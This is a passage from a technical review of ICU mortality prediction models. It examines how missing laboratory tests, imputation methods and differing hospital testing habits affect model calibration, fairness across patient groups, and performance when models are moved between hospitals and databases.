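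*The impact of different imputation methods on estimates and model performance* found even smaller effects in a model of premature mortality. Calibration hardly changed whether the model used only complete records, filled gaps with the most common value, or used single or multiple imputation. For women, the c-index, a measure similar to AUROC, was 0.867 with complete records and 0.871 to 0.872 with the other methods. The predictors included education and immigration status, so the data were unlike ICU records, where many tests are never ordered.

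### Mortality models that leave gaps unfilled

There is very little evidence on the calibration of imputation-free mortality models. The mortality results described earlier for these models are reported as AUROC, AUPRC or F1, which don't measure calibration. In theory these models have an advantage, because a network trained without class weights on incomplete records estimates risk from the measured values and the pattern of gaps, without inserting means into a formula learned from complete patients. It is unclear whether real networks achieve this with a few thousand deaths, and the class weights that some of them use would hide the advantage.

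The best evidence on masks is Singh and colleagues' comparison, in which adding the mask lowered the Brier score for death in hospital by only 0.002. The Brier score improves with better ranking as well as better calibration, and the AUROC also rose, so this small gain may not reflect better calibration. In the sepsis study, XGBoost had an hourly ECE after scaling of 0.0007 with missing values left empty and 0.0006 with them filled with averages. For the reasons given above, this difference is not meaningful.

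A simple experiment would be to train the same network without class weights, once with missing values filled in, once with masks, and once with missing values left out. Researchers could then plot separate calibration curves for patients with many tests and patients with few. The lactate example suggests that errors would concentrate in patients with few tests, where an overall curve can miss them.

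### Effects on different groups of patients

Hospitals do not test all groups equally, so a method of filling in missing values can help one group and harm another. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* describes three causes of unequal testing: some patients have poorer access to care, guidelines developed mainly for one group may recommend fewer tests for another, and doctors may order tests according to what they expect to find in a particular group.

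Filling each gap with the average of the patient's own group can be less accurate than using the population average, even though it seems fairer. Suppose the average measured lactate is 3.0 in a minority group and 2.0 in the whole population. If doctors test only the sickest patients in the minority group, its untested patients may have an average lactate of 1.8. The group average is then off by 1.2 and the population average by only 0.2. But if the untested patients had no access to a test, they may be as sick as the tested ones, with the same average of 3.0, and the group average is then the right one to use. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which average is better.

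The researchers tested the effect on 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III. They took the latest value of each of 67 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours and used logistic regression to predict death within the following seven days. Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer test orders than others, though nearly as many different kinds of test. The researchers then assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how many of the patients who died would not have received it.

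Filling in missing values with the population average gave an AUROC of 0.745, and using separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. Despite the similar AUROCs, the model missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among others when it used separate averages, and a smaller share when it used the population average. Separate averages were meant to protect Black patients, but they would have left more of those at high risk without priority care.

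Adding masks that mark which values are missing raised the overall AUROC to about 0.785 but did not remove the gaps between groups. Imputation by chained equations with masks and group membership gave the smallest AUROC gap between Black and non-Black patients, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients. In simulations with 1,000 minority patients among 101,000, the minority's AUROC could differ by more than 0.1 between two imputation methods, while the overall AUROC was almost the same.

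The MIMIC-III result calls for some caution. The test set was a tenth of the cohort, about 3,600 patients, so the share of deaths missed in a minority group depends on few deaths, and the reversal of a small difference between groups could be chance. The classifier was a logistic regression, which cannot adapt to missing values as a network can. The experiment measured which patients the classifier would miss, but not whether its predicted risks were accurate within each group. No comparable test exists for GRU-D or the imputation-free networks.

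Outside the ICU, *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that the populations for whom the PREVENT calculator is worst calibrated are also the most likely to lack the laboratory results it needs to produce a score. Recalibration can improve existing scores, but it doesn't help patients who have none. A model that accepts missing tests would give those patients a score, but its accuracy would need checking in that group.

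## Why patterns of missing tests differ between hospitals

A mask records whether staff took a measurement. That depends on how ill the patient is, but also on the unit's routines and the software that stores the results. Suppose two ICUs treat identical patients, and both sets of records are divided into four-hour columns. One unit tests lactate every six hours and the other once a day. Over 24 hours, the first fills four of the six lactate columns and the second fills one, so 33% and 83% of the values are missing. *Missingness as Stability* (2019) describes how fixed columns create such gaps. It also cites a finding that patients with more missing values in a severity score's variables died less often, even after adjustment for severity. A model that learned in the first unit that few tests mean low risk would underestimate the risk of patients in the second.

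Testing can also vary within one hospital for reasons other than illness. In *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025), Pradhan, Haug and Abu Hussein studied lactate tests in 15,601 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV. After adjusting for severity and other differences, they found that women had 6% fewer repeat tests than men, and patients with planned admissions had 70% more than the rest. Planned admissions often follow surgery, so many of those repeat tests may be routine rather than prompted by a doctor's concern.

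### How well the timing of a test predicts survival

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the act of ordering a test carries. They studied all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared models that predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. Some models used the test result, while others instead used the hour and weekday of the test and the time since the patient's previous test, if there was one. Every model also included age, sex and race.

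For 233 of the 272 tests, having an order for the test was associated with survival. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, were associated with better survival, because doctors order them at routine check-ups. In the models based on pairs of consecutive tests, timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped predict it.

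Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors in these hospitals saw mostly sick patients in the middle of the night, so even a normal result at 4 am was a worse sign than an abnormal result at 4 pm.

Missing tests partly reflect staff decisions, which is the strongest argument both for using masks and for distrusting them. In an ICU where nurses draw everyone's blood at 4 am, the hour of a test gives no information about the patient. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such variables might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. Most of their patients were not in intensive care, and they deliberately kept their models simple, using one test at a time. A model that uses many test results has less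 to gain from timing, as Pike found when predicting deaths in MIMIC-III.

### Lactate tests in Boston and Memphis

A 2021 study shows what happens when a model trained at one hospital is used at another with different testing habits. The researchers predicted when doctors would start vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. The three cohorts were 12,999 ICU stays at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, taken from MIMIC-III, and 2,137 ICU stays and 59,750 general ward admissions at Methodist LeBonheur Healthcare in Memphis. Patients who received vasopressors within the first six hours were excluded. Because the study predicted a treatment rather than death, its results bear on mortality only indirectly.

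The hospitals differed sharply in how often they tested lactate in the first 24 hours. In the table, cases are patients who later received vasopressors and controls are the rest.

| Cohort | Cases tested | Controls tested | A test multiplies the odds by | No test multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston ICU | 84.6% | 63.3% | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Memphis ICU | 19.6% | 9.9% | 1.97 | 0.89 |
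| Memphis wards | 8.9% | 0.9% | 10.0 | 0.92 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. In Boston, 15.4% of cases and 36.7% of controls had no lactate test, so a missing test multiplies the odds of needing vasopressors by 15.4/36.7, or 0.42. In the Memphis ICU, the factor is 80.4/90.1, or 0.89. A missing test is therefore a fairly strong sign that a patient is stable in Boston, but it means very little in Memphis, where not testing is close to normal practice.

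Suppose an untested Memphis patient's other results put her risk at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and, for simplicity, that those results do not already explain the missing test. A Boston model multiplies the odds by 0.42, which gives a risk of 9.5%. The Memphis factor gives 18.2%. The Boston model roughly halves her estimated risk because of a testing policy.

The error affects many patients in the Memphis ICU, where 89% had no lactate test, compared with 34% in Boston. A model trained only on whether Boston patients had a lactate test would give every untested patient a 5.2% risk of needing vasopressors, because 231 of Boston's 4,449 untested patients needed them. It would predict 99 cases among the 1,899 untested patients in the Memphis ICU, but 213 of them needed vasopressors.

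Recalibration would correct much of this particular error. If the Memphis staff multiplied every patient's odds by the same factor, chosen to make the total number of predicted cases correct, the untested patients would get a risk of 10.5%, close to the true 11.2%. The tested patients would get 27%, which is too high, since 22% of them needed vasopressors. But choosing the factor requires outcomes from Memphis, and a single factor cannot correct dozens of masks that each changed meaning in a different way.

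The measured values also reflect this difference in testing habits. Memphis ICU patients were less severely ill on average, yet among controls who had a lactate test, the median highest lactate was 2.2 in Memphis and 1.8 in Boston. This would be expected if Memphis doctors ordered the test only when they were already worried.

The table probably overstates the factors somewhat. Some patients started vasopressors between hours 6 and 24, so clinicians may have ordered some of the tests after starting the drug.

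### Which models travelled

The researchers fitted logistic regressions with two kinds of input, physiological values and masks. The physiological inputs were age and the latest value of 30 vital signs and laboratory tests, each with its square so that both low and high values could raise the risk. They filled gaps with a normal value chosen by hand. The 35 masks showed whether staff had taken a measurement in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at all. In each cohort, they fitted models with the physiological inputs alone, the masks alone and both together, for each horizon from one to twelve hours ahead. They tested every model on all three cohorts.

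When tested where they were trained, the models with both kinds of input always did best. For predictions four hours ahead, their AUROC was 0.889 in the Boston ICU, 0.822 in the Memphis ICU and 0.862 on the Memphis wards. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers computed them on the same patients used to fit the models.

Models that used only the missingness masks transferred worst between hospitals. In Boston, they ranked patients about as well as models that used the physiological inputs when predicting up to six hours ahead, and had a higher AUPRC. In Memphis, they often did no better than chance.

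When models were transferred between the Memphis wards and the Memphis ICU, those using both physiological measurements and masks outperformed those using measurements alone in 21 of 24 comparisons. From Boston to Memphis, the models with masks did better in only 2 of 24. Masks therefore seem to help where practice is similar, as it may be in two units of one hospital.

The researchers then trained models on both kinds of input but dropped the mask terms when making predictions. For models trained in Boston and tested in Memphis, this worked better than keeping the mask terms, and often better than training without them.

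Suppose a pipeline fills in missing lactates with a normal value of 1.5. Untested patients have a 5% risk of death, tested patients with a true lactate of 1.5 have a 12% risk, and tested patients with a lactate of 4 have a 25% risk. If the first two groups are equally large, their average risk is 8.5%, so a model without a mask to mark which values were measured estimates that going from 1.5 to 4 adds 16.5 points. A model with the mask can compare tested patients with each other, and it estimates 13 points. The extra 3.5 points come from which patients get tested, and without the mask they are included in the lactate weight.

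Without masks, the physiological Boston model learned an implausible relation between mean arterial pressure and risk. With masks, low pressure raised the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. Six physiological weights had significantly opposite signs in different cohorts without masks, but only two did with them.

The benefit was much less clear for models trained in Memphis, where keeping the masks usually worked best. The researchers also thought of the test only after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating elsewhere. The test relies on logistic regression adding up separate terms, so the masks' contribution is easy to remove. In GRU-D the masks act inside the gates, so they have no separate term to remove. One could set the masks to mark every value as measured, but no training record looked like that.

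However, masks still improved the whole-record sepsis model of Singh and colleagues at a second hospital, which they take as a sign that the model had not merely learned local habits. But the gain may come from the tests doctors order once they suspect sepsis, a reaction that is probably similar everywhere.

Singh and colleagues also report that entries to the PhysioNet Challenge 2019 scored substantially lower on a third hospital, whose data no participant had seen. Scores dropped more for entries with elaborate features derived from masks than for entries with simple masks or none. The two hospitals whose data was public already differed sharply in what they measured, since only one of them recorded end-tidal carbon dioxide, a measure taken from exhaled breath.

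### Missingness shift

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, give the problem a formal definition. Let x be a patient's complete values, measured or not, y the outcome and m the mask. Missingness shift occurs when

P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y), but P_train(m | x, y) ≠ P_use(m | x, y)

Two hospitals can have similar patients with the same illnesses but different rules for what gets recorded. For example, one health provider's records showed 40.5% of adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, when the true figure in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%, because many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump immediately with no change in anyone's health.

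Boston and Memphis do not fit the definition exactly, because their patients also differed. In the Boston ICU, 21.2% of patients died in hospital, compared with 16.8% in the Memphis ICU.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the mask is known, and depends on no variables or only on ones that are always recorded, the best prediction from the recorded values and the mask is the same at both hospitals. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift*, prove the same for any data missing at random. Under these conditions, a model that had learned this prediction perfectly could be used unchanged at a hospital with completely different testing rates.

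An example with 100 patients whose recorded data are identical shows when the result holds. Twenty have a high lactate and a 50% risk of death, and 80 have a normal lactate and a 5% risk. Three hospitals test them differently.

| Hospital | Whom staff test | Untested patients | High lactate among them | Risk for an untested patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at random | 90 | 18 | 14% |
| B | 60 at random | 40 | 8 | 14% |
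| C | all 20 with a high lactate and 40 others | 40 | 0 | 5% |

Hospitals A and B have very different missing rates, but a missing test means the same in both. At hospital C, doctors notice cold, mottled skin, which nobody enters in the grid, and test every patient who has it. The data there are therefore missing not at random, and a missing test suggests a lower risk of death. A model trained at C and used at A would predict 4.5 deaths among the 90 untested patients, when 12.6 would be likely. The guarantee therefore fails when doctors act on signs that the record lacks, which is also when masks are most informative.

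### Why unfilled gaps still carry the habits

Most models that avoid imputation can still be affected by differences in testing between hospitals, because they use the pattern of missing tests as freely as models that are given a mask showing which values are missing.

Models that take triples receive one item per measurement, so their input shows how often each test was done. Suppose a patient has a steady lactate of 2.0 and 24 hourly heart rates. In a unit that tests lactate every six hours, 4 of her 28 triples are lactate results, or 14%. In a unit that tests once a day, 1 of 25 is, or 4%. A set model such as SeFT that has learned to associate a larger share of lactate results with danger will predict a different risk for her in each unit. Each triple also includes the time of the measurement, so the model receives the timing information that Agniel and colleagues found so predictive,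 such as whether a test took place at 4 am.

Liu and colleagues' placeholder zeros and MissTSM's skipped cells also let a network detect when staff ran tests, and the network learns what their timing meant at the hospital that supplied the training data.

When XGBoost splits patients by whether their lactate is above 2.5, it also learns which side to put patients with no lactate value on. In Boston it would probably learn to put them on the low-risk side, because that best fits the outcomes of untested patients there. In the Memphis ICU, where nine out of ten patients have no lactate value, the model would then put all of them on that side, based on the minority of Boston patients who weren't tested.

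mTAND is partly protected, because its averages do not depend on how many times staff repeated a test with the same result. It still needs some rule for a patient with no lactate test, and that rule marks her as untested.

Filling in the missing values does not solve the problem either. A run of identical forward-filled values shows that testing stopped, and filling gaps with the average, 2.037, makes that number a code for "not measured". Multiple imputation hides the pattern better because its random draws look like real results. But the imputer is fitted to lactate results from the patients one hospital chose to test, and the Boston and Memphis ICUs tested different kinds of patient.

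### Remedies and what they assume

One simple remedy is to delete extra values at random during training, so that the model cannot depend too much on any one variable being present. Zhou and colleagues show that in linear regression, deleting values this way and scaling up the rest works like a penalty on large weights. The penalty on a variable's squared weight is proportional to m/(1 − m), where m is the share of values deleted. This ratio rises from 0.11 when training deletes 10% of values to 9 when it deletes 90%. The method is a general safeguard that uses no information about the hospital where staff will use the model.

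Their adaptation method does use information about the new hospital, though only its inputs and no outcomes:

1. For each variable, find the share of patients with a recorded value at the old hospital, q_old, and at the new one, q_new.
2. Compute the relative missingness r = 1 − q_new/q_old.
3. Delete each recorded value at the old hospital with probability r.
4. Train the model on the thinned records.

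In Boston, 65.8% of ICU patients had a lactate test, compared with 11.1% in Memphis, so r is 0.83. Deleting 83% of Boston's lactate results at random leaves about 14.3% of cases and 10.7% of controls with a test. Not having a test then multiplies the odds of death by 0.96. The table applies this to a Memphis patient whose other results imply a 20% risk.

| Source of the lactate factors | Risk if untested | Risk if tested |
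|---|---|---|
| Boston records, unchanged | 9.5% | 25% |
| Boston records, thinned at random | 19% | 25% |
| Memphis records | 18% | 33% |

Thinning almost removes the error for untested patients. It does not reduce it for tested patients, because random deletion keeps the ratio between cases and controls, while Memphis doctors chose whom to test more selectively. Thinning also discards five of every six lactate results, and it works in only one direction, since tests can't be added to Memphis records to make them look like Boston's. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that adjusts the weights directly and works in both directions.

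They tested both methods on patients from two eICU hospitals, using linear models to predict death within 48 hours. The table gives the AUROC at each hospital for models trained at the other hospital and, for reference, for a model trained at the same hospital.

| Model | Tested at hospital 1 | Tested at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the same hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other, unchanged | 0.593 | 0.576 |
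| Trained at the other, records thinned | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| Trained at the other, weights adjusted | 0.540 | 0.556 |

Both remedies made the ranking worse. The adjusted weights also made the predicted risks much less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.439 at hospital 1, compared with 0.143 for the unchanged model. Even the unchanged model did worse than predicting the average risk for every patient, which had an error of 0.089.

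The methods had worked on simulated data that met their assumptions, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to real hospitals breaking those assumptions. The patients at the two hospitals probably differed, and doctors do not skip tests at random. The experiment was also harder than most ICU tasks in one respect, because its inputs were all yes-or-no features in which a 0 could mean either "no" or "not recorded". An hourly grid normally comes with a mask that separates the two.

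StableMiss, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses the mask, the record of which values are missing. In principle, each pattern of missing values needs its own formula. For example, if lactate and a second marker always move together, lactate's weight should include the second marker's weight when that marker is missing. StableMiss trains one network to take the mask and produce the weights of a second network. The second network makes the prediction from the recorded values, with 0 in place of missing ones.

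However, some variables are always missing together in the training data, and the network may learn a shortcut that works only when they are missing together. StableMiss therefore weights the training records to make the variables as unrelated to one another as possible, and to do the same for the masks. For data missing at random, it also removes the relation between values and masks.

On house prices, the researchers trained with 50% of values missing and tested at other rates. With 80% missing, StableMiss's typical error was about $219,000 larger than when they trained it at that rate, and the next best method's was $381,000 larger. Averaged over the rates that differed from training, StableMiss's extra error was 38% smaller than the next best method's. The other tests used synthetic data, handwritten digits and road traffic, and none of the tests used patient records.

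The method's guarantee holds only if the patients and outcomes are the same in both places and measurements are missing at random. Hospital C in the example above breaks the second condition. The weighting could even do harm there, because it is meant to remove the link between values and masks, and in an ICU part of that link comes from doctors' judgement.

Another proposal splits the model into two parts. Each hospital trains its own version of the first part, which estimates a patient's actual condition from that hospital's records, taking its testing habits into account. All hospitals share the second part, which predicts the outcome from the estimated condition. The first part is in effect a local imputer, so this approach conflicts with the aim of predicting without estimating unmeasured values.

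Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) designed a model to transfer to new hospitals without local training. In *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, they report that the model, trained on MIMIC-III, made accurate predictions on eICU. It predicted missing and future measurements, so the result does not show whether a mortality model would transfer as well.

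### Changes within one hospital

A single hospital can also change over time. Public versions of MIMIC-III hide the real dates of care, so nearly all studies of it mix patients from different years in training and test sets. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the year of each stay under a special agreement. They predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays, always training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

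In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. If a model uses the codes as variables, the old heart rate variable is always missing after the change, and the new one is always missing before it. Zhou and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this case, with two identical variables, of which one is nearly always missing at the first site and the other at the second. A linear model trained at one site and used at the other without adaptation predicts no better than guessing the average.

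Other changes were unrelated to the new software. In 2004, for instance, staff suddenly began recording one blood pressure variable more often.

To fix this, Nestor and colleagues had experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so both heart rate codes fed one variable. All the models received forward-filled values, masks and time gaps, and were trained for each test year on all previous years. The table shows their average AUROC over the later years and the largest drop from the first test year.

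| Model | Original codes, average | Original codes, largest drop | Grouped, average | Grouped, largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Grouping raised every model's average by between 0.04 and 0.17 and reduced its largest drop. With the original codes, only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Nestor and colleagues suggest that its explicit treatment of missing values may have helped. With grouped variables, the random forest and logistic regression both outperformed GRU-D.

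The usual random split would have hidden most of the problem. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 when the researchers split the records randomly and 0.76 when they split them by date. With grouped variables, it scored 0.86 and 0.85.

Grouping variables corrects for changed labels, but it cannot restore a measurement that staff stopped taking. It also took expert work specific to this database. With grouped variables, models performed nearly as well with one year of training data as with ten, so a hospital might be able to keep its model current as its practices change by retraining on a recent year.

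### When the model changes what staff measure

Using a model can itself change the pattern. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2018) studied models whose inputs are measured differently in development and in use, such as a weight that patients report in one setting and nurses measure in the other. In their simulations, such differences could distort the predicted risks and weaken the ranking of patients by risk so much that a model was no longer clinically useful. They argue that a model can itself cause these differences, because doctors who know which inputs matter may measure them more carefully in patients they already suspect are in danger. They give reasons for this but no data from a deployed model.

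The Boston lactate figures show how large the effect could be. In the earlier example, a patient's other results imply a risk of 20%, but the model predicts 9.5% while she has no lactate test because it multiplies her odds by 0.42. If an unrelated alert prompts a nurse to order the test, the mask changes to 1 and the model multiplies her odds by 1.34 instead. Its prediction rises to 25% before the laboratory has returned a result, although her condition hasn't changed. If the higher prediction leads to more tests, and the model also counts tests, her predicted risk will keep rising.

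The opposite can happen when a hospital adopts a testing rule. If Boston decided to test every ICU patient's lactate on arrival, a model fitted earlier on the lactate mask alone would give every patient the risk of a tested patient, 14.8%. It would predict about 1,930 cases among 12,999 patients, whereas 1,499 occurred. The mask's AUROC would fall to 0.5 because its value would be 1 for every patient.

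A hospital can look for such effects by comparing how often staff order each test before and after it switches the model on. Retraining on the new records is riskier than retraining after a software change, because the old model's alerts led staff to order some of the tests in those records. A new model could learn that a test ordered after an alert is a sign of danger, and so use the old model's alerts as evidence about the patient.

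## How mortality models perform at hospitals they were not trained on

Hospitals differ in their testing habits, patients, equipment and treatments, which gives reason to expect a mortality model to do worse at a new hospital. External validation measures the combined effect of these differences. The broadest evidence comes from two studies that used four public databases and tested ordinary networks on databases they were not trained on. Both studies gave every network forward-filled values and masks.

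### Moving a network between four databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data. They started with 334,812 ICU stays in AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV and kept 188,821 for this task. They trained a GRU, a convolutional network and a transformer on each database, then tested each model on patients from the same database and from the other three.

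Van de Water and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with YAIB. The two studies share an author, the list of 52 variables, the exclusion rules and the treatment of missing measurements, so they are not independent. Each table cell gives the GRU's AUROC from the 2023 study, then from YAIB.

| Trained on | Tested on AmsterdamUMCdb | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
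| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.839 / 0.839 | 0.746 / 0.796 | 0.776 / 0.778 | 0.787 / 0.804 |
| HiRID | 0.753 / 0.805 | 0.859 / 0.848 | 0.730 / 0.773 | 0.756 / 0.805 |
| eICU | 0.825 / 0.821 | 0.800 / 0.794 | 0.856 / 0.860 | 0.848 / 0.860 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.816 / 0.816 | 0.808 / 0.785 | 0.821 / 0.817 | 0.869 / 0.876 |
| The other three, pooled | 0.827 / 0.825 | 0.785 / 0.796 | 0.828 / 0.824 | 0.839 / 0.839 |

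When models were tested on a database they were not trained on, their AUROC fell by an average of 0.067 in the 2023 study and 0.051 in YAIB, across twelve transfers from one database to another. These drops are several times larger than the differences between types of model within one database. Models trained on either of the two American databases transferred well to the other. In the 2023 study, the GRU trained on HiRID had the largest average drop, 0.113, and its AUROC fell from 0.859 on HiRID to 0.730 on eICU. In YAIB, the HiRID model's AUROC fell from 0.848 on HiRID to 0.773 on eICU, but its average drop was only 0.054, smaller than the MIMIC-IV model's 0.070.

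The type of network made a modest difference. Over the same twelve transfers in the 2023 study, the convolutional network lost 0.070 in AUROC on average and the transformer lost 0.083. The study's often-quoted drop of about 0.2 is for predicting acute kidney injury, not death, where a GRU trained on Amsterdam data scored 0.885 there and 0.675 on eICU.

A model whose score drops only slightly at a new hospital can also perform worse than one trained there. The eICU model in the 2023 study scored 0.856 on eICU and 0.848 on MIMIC-IV, but a GRU trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.869 there, which is 0.021 higher than the eICU model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a locally trained model for comparison.

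AUPRC is even easier to misread, because its chance level rises with the death rate. YAIB's model trained on HiRID had an AUPRC of 0.394 on HiRID patients and 0.461 on Amsterdam patients. The higher score doesn't mean the model predicted better in Amsterdam, where about 16% of patients died, roughly twice the share in HiRID. A model trained on Amsterdam patients reached 0.538 there.

The two studies' results differ by as much as 0.052 on the same transfer, from HiRID to Amsterdam, even though their pipelines are almost the same. Part of the reason may be that YAIB trained on equal-sized samples from each database. If one study found that an imputation-free network lost 0.03 less than an imputing one on a single transfer, the difference could easily be due to the set-up. Neither study included an imputation-free design.

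### Pooling, special training methods and fine-tuning

In both studies, a GRU trained on three databases and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single database, but not reliably better. Pooling should help because a habit peculiar to one hospital is less likely to hold in the others. On MIMIC-IV, however, the model trained only on eICU scored higher than the pooled model, with 0.848 against 0.839 in the 2023 study and 0.860 against 0.839 in YAIB. Adding two European hospitals to the American data therefore made the ranking of Boston patients worse.

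Rockenschaub and colleagues found that their pooled models also frequently overestimated risk at the new site, even though they had recalibrated each model with isotonic regression on patients from the training databases. One likely explanation for eICU is its lower death rate. There, 5.5% of patients died, compared with 7.3% to 15.8% in the other three databases, so a model calibrated on those three would predict too many deaths.

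Domain generalisation methods are designed to make models perform well in places not represented in their training data. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five of these methods with ordinary training, each time training on three databases and testing on the fourth. The table gives the AUROC for death in the ICU on the held-out database.

| Method | What it adds to training | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
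|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| CORAL | a penalty when the network's internal values differ between databases | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| VREx | a penalty when the error differs between databases | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Fishr | a penalty when the databases pull the weights in different directions | 0.803 | 0.679 | 0.803 | 0.690 |
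| MLDG | a preference for updates that also help databases left out of that step | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.837 |
| GroupDRO | extra weight on the database with the largest error | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.848 |

No method consistently beat ordinary training. GroupDRO came closest, performing significantly better in two of twelve experiments across mortality, kidney injury and sepsis, and never significantly worse. VREx produced the largest single gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the score for the same outcome on the other three databases. For mortality, most differences are about as small as the unexplained gap of up to 0.008 between the ordinary-training scores here and the pooled scores in the previous table.

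These methods look for relations that hold in every training database, and three databases are too few for much comparison. The study also treated eICU as a single site, although it covers 208 hospitals. The variety among those hospitals may be why the model trained on eICU performed well on other databases.

A hospital with some labelled data of its own can use it to adjust an imported model. Van de Water and colleagues took the GRU trained on eICU and continued its training on growing samples from HiRID, up to about 10,000 stays. At every sample size, the adjusted model ranked HiRID patients better than a GRU trained from scratch on the same sample, with the greatest advantage below 4,000 stays. The adjusted model had forward-filled inputs and masks throughout, so it could relearn what a missing test means at HiRID's hospital in Bern, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain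 came from that.

### How much hospitals differ within one database

Model performance varies widely between the hospitals in eICU, which an average over them does not show. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used the 46 hospitals with at least 500 eligible stays. They trained one logistic regression on half of these hospitals and tested it on each of the others separately. The AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals and ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the held-out hospitals.

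Some of the spread in scores between hospitals is due to chance. A hospital with 500 stays and a death rate of 9% has 45 deaths, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.688.

Calibration varied just as widely. The standardised mortality ratio, which is the observed-to-expected ratio for deaths, was 0.998 in cross-validation, close to the ideal of 1, but ranged from 0.56 to 1.43 at the held-out hospitals. The model predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred at the hospital with the lowest ratio, and about 30% fewer than occurred at the hospital with the highest.

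Johnson and colleagues also examined when a hospital would do better with its own model. At the largest test hospital, the imported model had an AUROC of 0.849. A local logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.614 when trained on the first 200 patients and only 0.796 when trained on 2,400. Johnson and colleagues list 82 features, many of them laboratory results, but do not state what input the regression received when a test result was missing.

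### Simpler models and a hospital in Dresden

Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared how well six kinds of model predict death in the ICU at a hospital they were not trained on. They trained each kind on MIMIC-IV and, separately, on 25,062 patients from a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, then tested each model on the other dataset. The inputs were 28 variables, mostly averages over the first 24 hours.

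XGBoost performed best when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained, with AUROCs of 0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 in Boston. Logistic regression's AUROC fell the least at the other hospital, by 0.065 when trained in Dresden and tested in Boston, and by 0.061 in the other direction. A neural network's AUROC fell the most, by 0.115 and 0.102. The explainable boosting machine, a model of intermediate complexity that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds the curves up, had the highest AUROCs at the other hospital. Its AUROC was less than 0.01 below XGBoost's at the hospital where it was trained.

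The study covers only two hospitals, and its significance tests rest on 25 evaluations per model that reuse the same patients in overlapping folds. The ranking of the models is therefore well supported for Dresden and Boston but less so for other pairs of hospitals. The researchers measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, but not calibration.

Their treatment of gaps matters here because the two hospitals record such different things.

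| Variable | Missing in MIMIC-IV | Missing in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 40.0% | 0.3% |
| Albumin | 73.2% | 28.6% |
| Share of oxygen in the air breathed | 46.4% | 1.3% |
| Respiratory rate | 0.2% | 41.9% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 0.2% | 56.3% |

Bohlen and colleagues dropped patients who lacked more than half of the variables, filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients, and did not give the models masks. A mask for lactate would have been almost useless in Dresden, where nearly every patient had a lactate result.

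Imputation did not remove the effects of the hospitals' different recording habits. Room air is 21% oxygen, and Dresden probably recorded that figure for patients who were not on a ventilator. The average there was 31%, compared with 55% in MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, where the field is often blank. As a result, the models learned to associate a lower oxygen share with a higher risk of death in Boston but a lower risk in Dresden. Imputation may have made this worse, since the Boston patients with a recorded value were probably the ones on oxygen support, and their values then filled the gaps for patients breathing room air.

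The simple and complex models learned much the same direction of association with death for each variable, including the misleading ones. Bohlen and colleagues therefore suspect that complex models lose more performance at new hospitals because they also learn subtler local patterns.

They also trained models on increasingly large samples of Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 added patients from MIMIC-IV, to measure how much local data makes outside data unnecessary. The added patients stopped helping once there were about 500 local patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for the explainable boosting machine and 4,250 for XGBoost.

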